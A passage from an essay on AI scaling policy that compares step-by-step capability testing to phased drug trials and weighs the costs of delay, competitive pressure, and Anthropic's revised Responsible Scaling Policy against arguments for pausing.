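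The Rennes volunteers had signed consent forms, lived under observation and bore nearly all the danger themselves. AI scaling can harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as someone whose hospital loses its computers in an AI-assisted attack and who may never have heard of the model. The case for stopping early is therefore stronger for AI than for a drug trial, even where the evidence of danger is weaker.

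### The case against small steps

Smaller steps require more rounds of testing. Anthropic aimed to complete a full round of tests and reach a decision within about a month. If training stops for each round, 100-fold growth involves 4 months of testing with fourfold steps and 12 months with 1.5-fold steps. At ninefold growth a year, 100-fold growth would take about 25 months without pauses, so testing at every 1.5-fold step would add about half to the total time. At 81-fold growth a year, it would nearly double the total time.

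Delay also harms people. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to bring many more such cures. This is a serious objection to a long halt but a weaker one to a few months of testing, particularly since an early catastrophe could delay the benefits for much longer.

Testing more often can make each test worse, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval. The Rennes trial supports this finding, since its daily checks did not include cognitive tests and could easily have missed a slight loss of memory. One solution is to run quick automated tests at every small step and the full set only at larger steps, or as soon as a quick test shows something new. Anthropic suggested this kind of staged testing in 2023. It works only if the quick tests can detect a change, and no one can guarantee that they will detect a sudden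 one.

Competition is the hardest problem. Anthropic argues that if one company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument was its main reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises the company for abandoning a promise not to move ahead when that would be dangerous.

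Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has, or will soon have, a model that can greatly accelerate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart, so this may rarely happen. The promise is therefore least likely to apply when the race is closest, which is also when the pressure to take large steps is greatest.

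The argument about rivals is a good reason for a common rule, but it doesn't show that large steps are safe. Drug companies also compete, but European regulators can make all of them wait for the previous cohort's results, so no sponsor falls behind by being careful. Amodei wants an American law to do the same for AI, along with international coordination that includes China. Without that coordination, developers could move to wherever the rules are loosest, as most of the drug researchers polled in 2018 said trial sponsors already do.

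Häggström rejects the whole approach, comparing AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 50 km/h is not enough and the driver has to stop. The comparison is fair if no test can detect the threshold, since smaller steps would only reach it later. It is too pessimistic if tests can sometimes reveal the threshold, or if developers use the extra time to build better safeguards. Amodei makes the second argument. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for studying these dangers, but that another year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that slows down without improving its tests or safeguards would gain almost nothing.
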